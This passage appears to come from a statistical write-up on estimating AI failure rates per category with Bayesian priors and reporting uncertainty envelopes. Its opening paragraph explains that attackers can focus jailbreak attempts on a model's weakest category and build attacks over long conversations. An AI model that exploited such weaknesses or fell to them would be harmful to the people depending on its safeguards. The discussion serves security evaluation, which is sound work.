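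The profile is hard to transfer to jailbreaks because, while ordinary users may have stable habits, an attacker can put every attempt into the weakest category. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from security, which has to account for deliberate attackers. Their model also assumes independent tasks in fresh sessions, so it does not suit attacks that build up over a long conversation.

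The width of an envelope depends on which priors the analyst includes. For a category with two successes in the running example, the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is between 16% and 18% under beta priors across the 95% range for α, but 1% under the NPMLE. An envelope built only from beta priors would look precise but hide the effect of choosing the beta family, which is the assumption that matters most for that decision.

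An analyst who must report a single number can use the midpoint of the possible posterior means. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) notes that, for squared error, this choice minimizes the largest regret, which is the extra expected error compared with an analyst who knows which prior in the set is correct. In the earlier example with two attempts per category, the posterior mean after two successes could be anywhere from 50% to 87.5%. The midpoint is 69%, compared with 64% under the beta prior. The full range belongs next to whichever figure the analyst reports.
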